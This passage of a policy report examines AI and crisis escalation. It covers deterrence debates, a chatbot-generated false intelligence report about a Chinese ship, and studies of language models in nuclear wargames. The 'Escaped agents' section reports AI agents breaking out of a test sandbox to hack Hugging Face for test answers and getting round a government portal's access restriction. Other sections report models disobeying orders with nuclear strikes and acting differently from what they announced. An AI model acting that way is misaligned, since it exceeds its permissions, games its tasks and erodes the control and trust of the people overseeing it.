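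Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, so its rivals could justify sabotage as self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also expect states to start with small actions that show how seriously they take the danger. Such brinkmanship could persuade a cautious rival to negotiate. But a rival that had publicly promised severe retaliation, as Wildeford and Delaney say the United States might, would find it hard to back down.

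In the essay for IAPS, Delaney estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months. If that happened, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together these estimates give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working as described.

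The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China would sabotage American projects and the United States would refuse to back down. The threat would lead to confrontation in two cases for every three in which it led to restraint. The numbers are one researcher's judgement, and Delaney notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected strong retaliation. He thinks the United States would be more willing to compromise if China also limited its own AI development. If China sabotaged American projects while continuing to race, the United States would probably escalate.

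### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Unlike mutual assured destruction (MAD), which lets a state wait until its rival attacks, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires a state to act before its rival achieves AI dominance, because afterwards it may be unable to act at all.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They say MAIM resembles American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme more than it resembles nuclear retaliation, and that critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of MAD. They add that the risk of sabotage can discourage a state even if it doesn't know who sabotaged its project. That may be so, but a government that blamed the wrong country could still retaliate against it. The comparison with Iran is not very reassuring either, because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran within six months of the essay's publication, and Iran had no nuclear weapons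 with which to respond.

A government that plans to act first must decide when, and it can do better to attack before it knows whether a rival's project is dangerous. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the project is dangerous, and it will know for certain in a month. Sabotage would always work if it came in time, but the government would lose 20 to retaliation. If a dangerous project got out of reach first, the government would lose 100. It should wait if a dangerous project would have less than a 25 per cent chance of getting out of reach within the month. Above that, it does better to attack at once, even though half of such attacks would hit harmless projects. Inspectors who could settle the question within a week would make waiting safer, because the project would have less time to get out of reach.

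Rehman and colleagues fear that such pressures would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each state attacks because it expects the other to attack first. Schelling's analysis of surprise attack gives some reason to doubt this spiral, because wrecking a rival's data centres, unlike a disarming nuclear strike, would not protect the attacker's own if the rival's missiles and hackers could still reach them. Fear that a rival's project will soon be unstoppable is a stronger reason to attack early than fear that the rival will attack first.

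That could change if AI systems carried out much of the sabotage, or protected their owners from it. Data centres would then be weapons as well as targets, and a state might destroy its rival's data centres to prevent an attack on its own. Cold War strategists wanted cities to remain vulnerable so that neither side would risk a war, but they wanted the weapons needed for retaliation to be secure. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave data centres vulnerable, like cities. Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD by making first strikes part of the system. He, Frelinger and Mueller prefer to make AI infrastructure more resilient.

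Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would cause more panic than one in which each side could see and disrupt the other's work. Their case is strongest if one state could suddenly get far ahead. If superintelligence instead arrives through many small and uneven advances, as Mazarr expects, destroying any single project may not be worth the risk.

Keeping projects vulnerable would also be difficult. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want developers to forgo the strongest cybersecurity, so that rival governments could watch their work and disrupt it without missiles. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to keep model weights away from terrorists and criminals. Companies would therefore need defences that stopped everyone except the most capable foreign governments, and would have to keep adjusting them as AI made other hackers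 more capable.

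## How small errors turn into escalation

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo as nuclear weapons components. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Some later summaries wrongly date the incident to September.

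### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) traces the error to an analyst at US Special Operations Command, who asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

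Commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board. Shortly before the operation, officials checked the underlying intelligence more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. It added no evidence about the cargo, but it put a chatbot's guess in the format officers associate with an analyst's judgement. If the report had said that a chatbot identified the cargo and nobody had checked, someone might have asked questions before any aircraft took off.

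People caught the error, but nobody has publicly explained what made them look. If the military reviews the intelligence before every boarding, a similar error would probably face the same check, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the next error may get through. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that it is unclear which checks the report had already passed, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had misread the evidence. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

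The account rests entirely on anonymous sources. Four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, but only two described the preparations to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source's claim that the episode "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted.

An earlier case suggests that war was not the most likely outcome. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks, and inspectors who searched it in a Saudi port found none. China was furious but did not retaliate with force. But China had agreed to the search, and an armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been much more dangerous. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies can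 be wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo even without AI.

### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

Intelligence errors are common and most do little harm. The damage a false alarm does depends largely on how likely an attack already seemed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise. Let q be the chance of an attack before the alarm, s the chance that the alarm sounds if there is an attack, and f the chance that it sounds if there is none. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is

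sq / [sq + f(1 − q)].

Suppose an alarm sounds in 95 per cent of periods with an attack and 2 per cent of periods without one. In calm periods, when the chance of attack is 0.01 per cent, the chance of attack after an alarm is still only about 0.5 per cent. Over 10,000 such periods, the alarm would sound about once for a real attack and 200 times for nothing. In a crisis, when the chance of attack is already 1 per cent, the same number of periods would produce 95 real alarms and 198 false ones, so the chance of attack after an alarm would be about 32 per cent.

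In the earlier examples of first-strike advantage, the threshold for attacking was a 57 per cent chance of being attacked for a government with secure forces and 18 per cent for one with vulnerable forces. After an alarm in a calm period, the estimated chance of attack is far below both thresholds. After an alarm in a crisis, it is high enough to justify an attack by the government with vulnerable forces, but not by the one with secure forces. With this alarm, a single false alarm would bring a government with vulnerable forces to its threshold if it already put the chance of attack above about 0.5 per cent. For a government with secure forces, the figure is 2.7 per cent.

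A second sensor can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. The table gives the chance of an attack when both sensors are as accurate as the alarm in the example.

| Chance of attack beforehand | First sensor alone sounds an alarm | First sounds, second stays silent | Both sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 18% |
| 1% | 32% | 2.4% | 96% |
| 5% | 71% | 11% | 99% |

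Reports confirm one another only if their sources are independent. If several offices had repeated the analyst's report about the Chinese ship, a commander might have counted each repetition as a separate confirmation, even though all of them would have come from one chatbot's answer.

Alarms may also become less reliable in a crisis. Armed forces move more, hold exercises and hide their launchers, and software trained on peacetime data may mistake these precautions for preparations to attack. If the false-alarm rate rose from 2 to 10 per cent, an alarm in the crisis would imply only a 9 per cent chance of attack. A government that still assumed the peacetime rate would put the chance at 32 per cent, and might strike on evidence that did not justify it.

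Smaller steps, such as boarding a ship, require less certainty. A commander who thinks that letting nuclear components through would be ten times as bad as boarding an innocent ship should board if the chance that the report is right exceeds about 9 per cent. If the commander thinks a wrongful boarding would be as bad as letting the components through, because it might lead to fighting with China, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The United States had gone to war vowing to keep nuclear weapons from Iran (Hindustan Times), so its officers had reason both to find the report plausible and to fear ignoring it.

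### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to advise his superiors, and he judged the report to be a false alarm. Ground radars showed no missiles, and he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

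The silent radars should have reduced his fear, as in the table. The small number of missiles was even stronger evidence of a false alarm. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show a few. The chance of seeing such an alarm would then be 0.95 per cent during an attack and 2 per cent without one. Seeing it would therefore lower the probability of an attack from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

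Petrov reasoned from his knowledge of how a government would fight a nuclear war, which was not built into the warning system. He later said he had been far from certain. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack, since his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation.

Petrov also knew that a new machine had raised the alarm, while the officers who received the report on the Chinese ship had no obvious sign that they were relying on a chatbot.

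### Trusting the machine too much

The chatbot's misreading of the cargo was a false alarm, and sending it out as established fact was over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's advice without testing it. Several people told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that, according to one source, similar errors had appeared elsewhere in American intelligence since the tools became common.

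People relied too heavily on automated systems before chatbots existed. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the system's software.

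Governments often promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve what a machine recommends. This protects against errors only if the person examines the evidence. If a reviewer checks one report in five and approves the rest, and proper checking catches nine false reports in ten, the reviewer will stop only 18 per cent of the false reports. The review may also make everyone else more confident in the reports, because they assume someone has checked them.

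American practice gives some cause for concern. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools and that there is no single standard for verifying their output. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months. Yet *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) cites a government audit which found that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI use had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

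Even accurate tools can increase the number of false reports if people use them to write more reports. An agency that produced 100 reports a month, two of them false, might use AI to produce 1,000 with half the error rate. It would then issue ten false reports a month instead of two. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each report would also get a tenth of the attention.

### Less time to check

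Officials were able to stop the boarding in time because aircraft had to take off and people had to prepare. If an armed drone had been close to the ship, with permission to act on the latest intelligence, the correction might have come too late.

If each check took ten minutes and caught 60 per cent of the remaining errors, one check would let through 40 per cent of errors and three would let through about 6 per cent. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. Leaders have only part of that time to decide, because warning systems need several minutes to detect an attack and orders take time to reach the forces.

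AI could give leaders more time to decide by sorting data faster, but armed forces mostly want the speed so they can act before their enemies do. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 covers everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Some intelligence officials told CNN that analysts were already under pressure to work faster because of AI.

Chinese observers noticed the same problem. Two days after CNN's report, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), which quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University on the danger of putting speed before verification. Feng used the incident to argue for cooperation between the two countries. China might not have responded so calmly if Americans had boarded the ship.

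### When machines react to each other

Automated systems that respond directly to one another can magnify an error before anyone notices it. On 6 May 2010, for example, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to a large sale and to each other. During the worst 14 seconds, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 futures contracts, mostly among themselves. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

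Armed drones or cyber-defences could behave similarly. If two systems each answered the other's last move with a response 20 per cent stronger, the tenth response would be about six times as strong as the original move. If each response was 20 per cent weaker, the tenth would be about a tenth as strong. Each system might pass every test on its own, because the danger depends on how the two interact, and neither government can test its software against its rival's secret code. No one has the power to pause two rival armed forces, as an exchange operator can pause trading.

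This mechanism has less evidence than the others. No two military AI systems are publicly known to have drawn their governments into a crisis by reacting to each other. Commanders can also limit the risk by letting software act alone only in defence, or only up to a fixed level of force.

### Mistaking a reaction for a plan

A government may see correctly what its rival has done but misunderstand why. In October 1962, an American spy plane lost its way and entered Soviet airspace, and Soviet commanders had to guess why it was there. Such misunderstandings are especially dangerous when the rival is responding to something the government itself did.

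After the earlier false alarm raises its estimate of the chance of attack from 1 to 32 per cent, the government puts its forces on alert. This alarms its rival, which moves its missile launchers out of their bases. The government believes that a rival planning an attack would do this 90 per cent of the time and a peaceful one only 10 per cent of the time, so it raises its estimate to 81 per cent. That is above the threshold for striking first even when retaliation would be strong.

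The mistake is to treat the dispersal as independent evidence. If a peaceful rival facing an alert might disperse its launchers 80 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise only from 32 to 35 per cent. In this example, one faulty alarm and one bad assumption turn a government's mild concern into a reason for nuclear war, although its rival never planned an attack. Software that tracked only the enemy's forces would make this mistake routinely. To avoid it, the software would also need information about its own side's alerts and exercises, which commanders may want to keep secret.

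### Escaped agents

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may take hostile-looking actions that nobody ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were looking for the test answers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), says the agent cheated at its assigned task rather than going rogue.

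For several days Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous AI agent without naming its owner. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source on 21 July. OpenAI says its own security team spotted the unusual activity, but BGR's *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System* reports that the company realised what had happened only after Hugging Face had announced the breach and told the FBI.

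In a similar case in June, an OpenAI agent was looking for health statistics on an Australian government portal. The portal refused it access to some files, and the agent found a way round the restriction. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but told Australia only on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox. The portal's systems had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate statistics and file names but no patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to the head of OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*.

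Neither case caused an international crisis, but both took place in favourable conditions. Hugging Face could work with OpenAI, and Australia is a close American ally that learned of the intrusion from the company responsible. But if an American agent entered a Chinese defence network during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese investigators might find a skilled intruder using unknown software flaws and conclude that the US government had sent it. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test* reports that Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated. A government might draw the same inference and then assume that the lab was working for Washington.

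Even a truthful denial would do little to reassure Beijing, because a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to blame a failed test. A channel for reporting AI incidents could help, but only if the company discovered the problem and told its own government quickly. OpenAI took at least ten days to notify Australia, which would be dangerously long in a military crisis.

Identifying the model would not show who was using it, because both the US government and its enemies can use American models. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped a user linked to Iran who had used its Claude models to gather targeting information on the US Navy.

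As accidents of this kind become better known, governments have more reason to doubt that an intrusion is deliberate. That should make them slower to retaliate, but it also makes it easier for attackers to pass off deliberate intrusions as accidents. A government that always accepted this excuse would invite more attacks, but if it never did, it would eventually retaliate for a real accident.

### Could AI prevent these mistakes?

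AI could also make misjudgment less likely. Human analysts overlook evidence, tire and see what they expect to see. AI systems can search far more images and messages, compare an alarm with past errors, and look for harmless explanations that a frightened officer might ignore. A separate system told to challenge the report about the Chinese ship might have found the mistake before anyone ordered aircraft into the air. Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI.

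The ship incident does not show that AI makes intelligence worse overall. Journalists hear about alarming failures more often than about errors that software prevented. Judging the overall effect would require comparing the error rates of similar reports written with and without AI, and no such figures are public.

Better warning systems would usually reassure leaders, because most of the time there is no attack. In the crisis example, if the system raises no alarm, the estimated chance of attack falls from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. Leaders who trust the system then have less reason to put their forces on alert.

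A more accurate alarm is more dangerous when it is wrong, because a government has more reason to act on it. If AI cut the rate of false alarms from 2 to 0.2 per cent, an alarm in a crisis would imply an 83 per cent chance of attack instead of 32 per cent. A government with vulnerable forces, which would attack first if it put that chance above 18 per cent, would act on either alarm, so it would be safer with the one that gives a tenth as many false alarms. A government with secure forces, whose threshold is 57 per cent, would act only on the more accurate alarm. The improvement would therefore create a small risk of it starting a war by mistake, which it did not face before. It could avoid that risk by waiting for more evidence, since it could still retaliate after an attack.

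Nobody can measure the accuracy of a nuclear warning system as precisely as these figures imply. Engineers have many examples of false alarms but none of a large nuclear attack, so they must train and test their systems partly on simulations. A model could learn to ignore sunlight on clouds and still fail on something its designers had not imagined. Leaders would be safest treating the model's output as one piece of evidence and comparing it with readings from different kinds of sensors and the judgments of people who have not seen that output.

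## What simulated crises show about people and language models

No two governments have yet confronted each other over advanced AI, so researchers study simulated confrontations. In a wargame, players act as leaders and decide what to do as a crisis unfolds. Since 2024, many of the players have been language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

Human players' beliefs about AI shape what they do. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams represent technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. The game's developers report that a race usually starts, and that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. In the game, interruptions to the chip supply slow progress without stopping it and make the rivalry less stable.

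*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants considered how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their answers depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who expected AGI to give the first country to build it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's view of when the pressure for war would be greatest, although the participants may have shared the two analysts' assumptions.

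People may also act more boldly in a game than they would in office. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warn in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give players a strong bias towards action.

### The first tests of language models

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the nuclear strikes were rare and that peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones.

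The most aggressive and erratic model was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. This suggests that such training helps, but a single model is weak evidence, since it may have differed from the others in many ways. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, and better reasoning did not prevent it. Some of these models disobeyed a superior's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

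Rivera's study had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a crisis game, and ran the same game with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Players advised the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. After the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, they had to plan a response.

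GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational of the three. It fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which put protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation last.

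Each model also wrote out a discussion among the members of its imaginary team, who hardly disagreed. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions. Governments consult several advisers partly so that somebody will object, and a model that plays all the advisers may not produce those objections.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play against each other in much longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

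On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on cities. Once a side had acted at the nuclear level, it ran a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raised its action by up to three rungs. Only that side knew the escalation was accidental, and some models planned to exploit the confusion.

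At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side reached the level of threatening the other's cities in 76 per cent. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
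| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times by accident |

The first column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it includes two higher rungs at which a state threatens cities without striking them. News coverage has added to the confusion by giving the same percentage for nuclear threats rather than use, as in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).

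The models often did not do what they had announced. Claude's actions roughly matched its announcements 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 75 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Claude was reliable when the stakes were low, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced. In one game it announced a nuclear threat and then chose a conventional assault. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and predicted another conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

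Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Without one, it lost all four games against other models and crossed the tactical threshold in only one of six appearances. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and crossed the threshold in all of them. A test without time pressure would have made it look far more restrained than it was.

But the games with deadlines also had more desperate scenarios. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne accepts that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Not every model followed the briefing about striking first. Gemini launched an all-out attack on its fourth turn against GPT-5.2, but Claude began its game against Gemini by sending its forces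 back to their starting positions because the intelligence was uncertain, and it went on to win.

Opponents seldom backed down after a threat. The models issued 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent reduced its force on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. Judging whether the threats failed would also require knowing how often opponents reduced force without being threatened. GPT-5.2 issued 241 of the threats, so the result mostly describes how opponents responded to a model that often did not do what it announced.

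Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. However, when GPT-5.2 played itself, both sides were again highly credible, but neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. With only one such game per model, we can conclude at most that credibility brings peace only if the players are credibly committed to restraint.

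Brinkmanship usually ends when one side gives way, as Khrushchev did in 1962, but no model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even a symbolic one. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but the most conciliatory action any of them took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices.

### Did the models escalate, or did the game make them?

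The scoring in Payne's game helps explain why. The side that took the more forceful action usually gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. The game counted mutual destruction as an outcome only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a player could win by launching alone. A real government in that position would expect retaliation. The models did not see the numbers behind the ladder, but they did see how territory changed after each turn and could learn which actions gained it.

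The briefings had a similar effect. Payne treats the models' references to closing windows of opportunity as support for the theory that shifting power encourages early attacks. But when Claude, playing a rising power, decided to press its advantage, it cited a line in its instructions saying that the opportunity might not come again. It may have been following its briefing rather than arriving at the logic of preventive war on its own.

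League and Dawson came closest to a replication but got a different result. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, they avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides still found a way out of the crisis. In the third, the researchers told that same side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

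This suggests that assigned goals cause much of the escalation. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they changed both the goals in Payne's game and the way players chose their moves. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model and scenario to find out which change matters.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Models learn from a public literature that contains much about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they keep their doubts private. Both explanations could be right, since a model might have learned an aggressive style of reasoning that it uses mainly when someone tells it to win.

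*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with people in four simulations of real-world crises. The models chose much as people did at first but diverged from them in later rounds. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, whereas some other recent studies found aggressive reasoning.

The largest test of nuclear decisions so far also found much less nuclear use than Payne did. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country involved and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

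Part of the gap comes from counting decisions instead of games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. A model that rarely recommends nuclear use in a single answer could still be fairly likely to recommend it at some point in a long crisis. The rules and briefings probably account for much of the remaining gap between 47 and 95 per cent.

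*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much a language model's advice depends on wording. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. The instructions told the models to win and did not mention civilians or ethics, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

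When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. With the English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to write out its reasoning in English, and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

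GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the studies by Payne, Jensen and Touchent, so calling a model "hawkish" or "restrained" means little without describing the test. It launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game but rarely chose to use nuclear weapons in Jensen's scenarios. In Payne's games, it was cautious until it faced a deadline.

### Familiar dilemmas with higher stakes

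*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 safety-related scenarios based on six classic games. In one, based on the prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice.

Each model usually played against a copy of itself. The models failed to reach the best joint outcome in 39 per cent of cases, but the rate varied greatly between games.

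| Game | Problem facing the players | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and a collision is the worst result | 77% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation is best, but only if the other side cooperates too | 57% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to agree but prefer different agreements | 47% |
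| Coordination | Both must choose the same option | 80% |
| No conflict | Both do best by choosing the same obvious action | 100% |

The 39 per cent does not measure malice. In the prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate may be prudent, because a country that limits its weapons while its rival does not gets its worst outcome. In the battle of the sexes, the two players may simply have guessed differently. The stag hunt result is more worrying for an AI race. Even copies of the same language model often failed to cooperate, although in some models of the race, as in the stag hunt, mutual restraint is stable once each side trusts the other.

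The models also differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the cooperative outcome 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast only 2 per cent. Adding explicit payoff numbers to the stories made models more selfish on average. Given only the numbers, they defected in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. A planner who gives a model a crisis as a payoff table might therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes it in words.

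Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve outcomes by changing the rules. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player helped most, raising the rate of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. Messages and contracts helped overall, but in Chicken they raised the collision rate from 6 per cent to 26 and 38 per cent respectively. When a model learned that the other side would swerve, it often drove straight on. The scenarios, which another language model wrote, describe invented institutions that always work as promised, so the gain from a mediator is little evidence that Washington and Beijing could find one they both trusted.

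### Using models in crisis planning

Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles, but that armed forces already use models to advise human strategists. In Payne's games, a model's choice took effect immediately, whereas an official can reject a model's advice, ask for more evidence or consult someone else. But people do not always check, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed. These experiments measure what models choose, and studying how their advice affects officials would require human participants.

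A model could also do harm by leaving out options. An official who receives four forceful options may choose the mildest without noticing that none of them is a concession. Payne's models never made a concession, so planners should ask explicitly how their government could compromise or accept a loss. Jensen and colleagues asked models arms-control questions that offered only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" as answers. When they let models reject both answers on a sample of these questions, the models did so 14 times and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

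Planners should also ask a model the same question more than once, because a single answer may not be typical. In Jensen's study, all five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. But consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

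Running a model thousands of times shows how the model tends to behave, but not whether a Chinese or American leader would do the same. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened in the game. A model playing China in a future crisis might likewise repeat past crises described in its training data. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise in which NATO defence attachés played against an AI-run Russian team to test whether it was a credible opponent. Convincing an experienced officer is a useful test of realism, but it cannot show that Moscow would make the same choices.

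Panda and Reddie see more promise in having models support human players. Models can write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions, suggest how an adversary might respond and search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns after a game. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also recommends using models to explore possibilities rather than to predict what will happen. Mistakes matter less in this work because people have time to find them.

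The evidence does not support acting on a model's first answer in a real crisis. Any government that plans to consult a model should first test that exact system with the instructions and documents it would use in a crisis, both with and without deadlines. It would have to repeat the tests after each update, since these results may not carry over to the next version.

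## Making restraint credible and misunderstandings less dangerous

Each danger needs a different remedy. Testing a language model before a crisis can remove one source of error, but it will not reassure a government that expects a rival to overpower it in three years. To solve that commitment problem, the rival must make promises that will still bind it once it is stronger. To calm the fear of a first strike, governments need nuclear forces and AI programmes that can survive an attack. To deal with accidents and misreadings, they need to communicate quickly.

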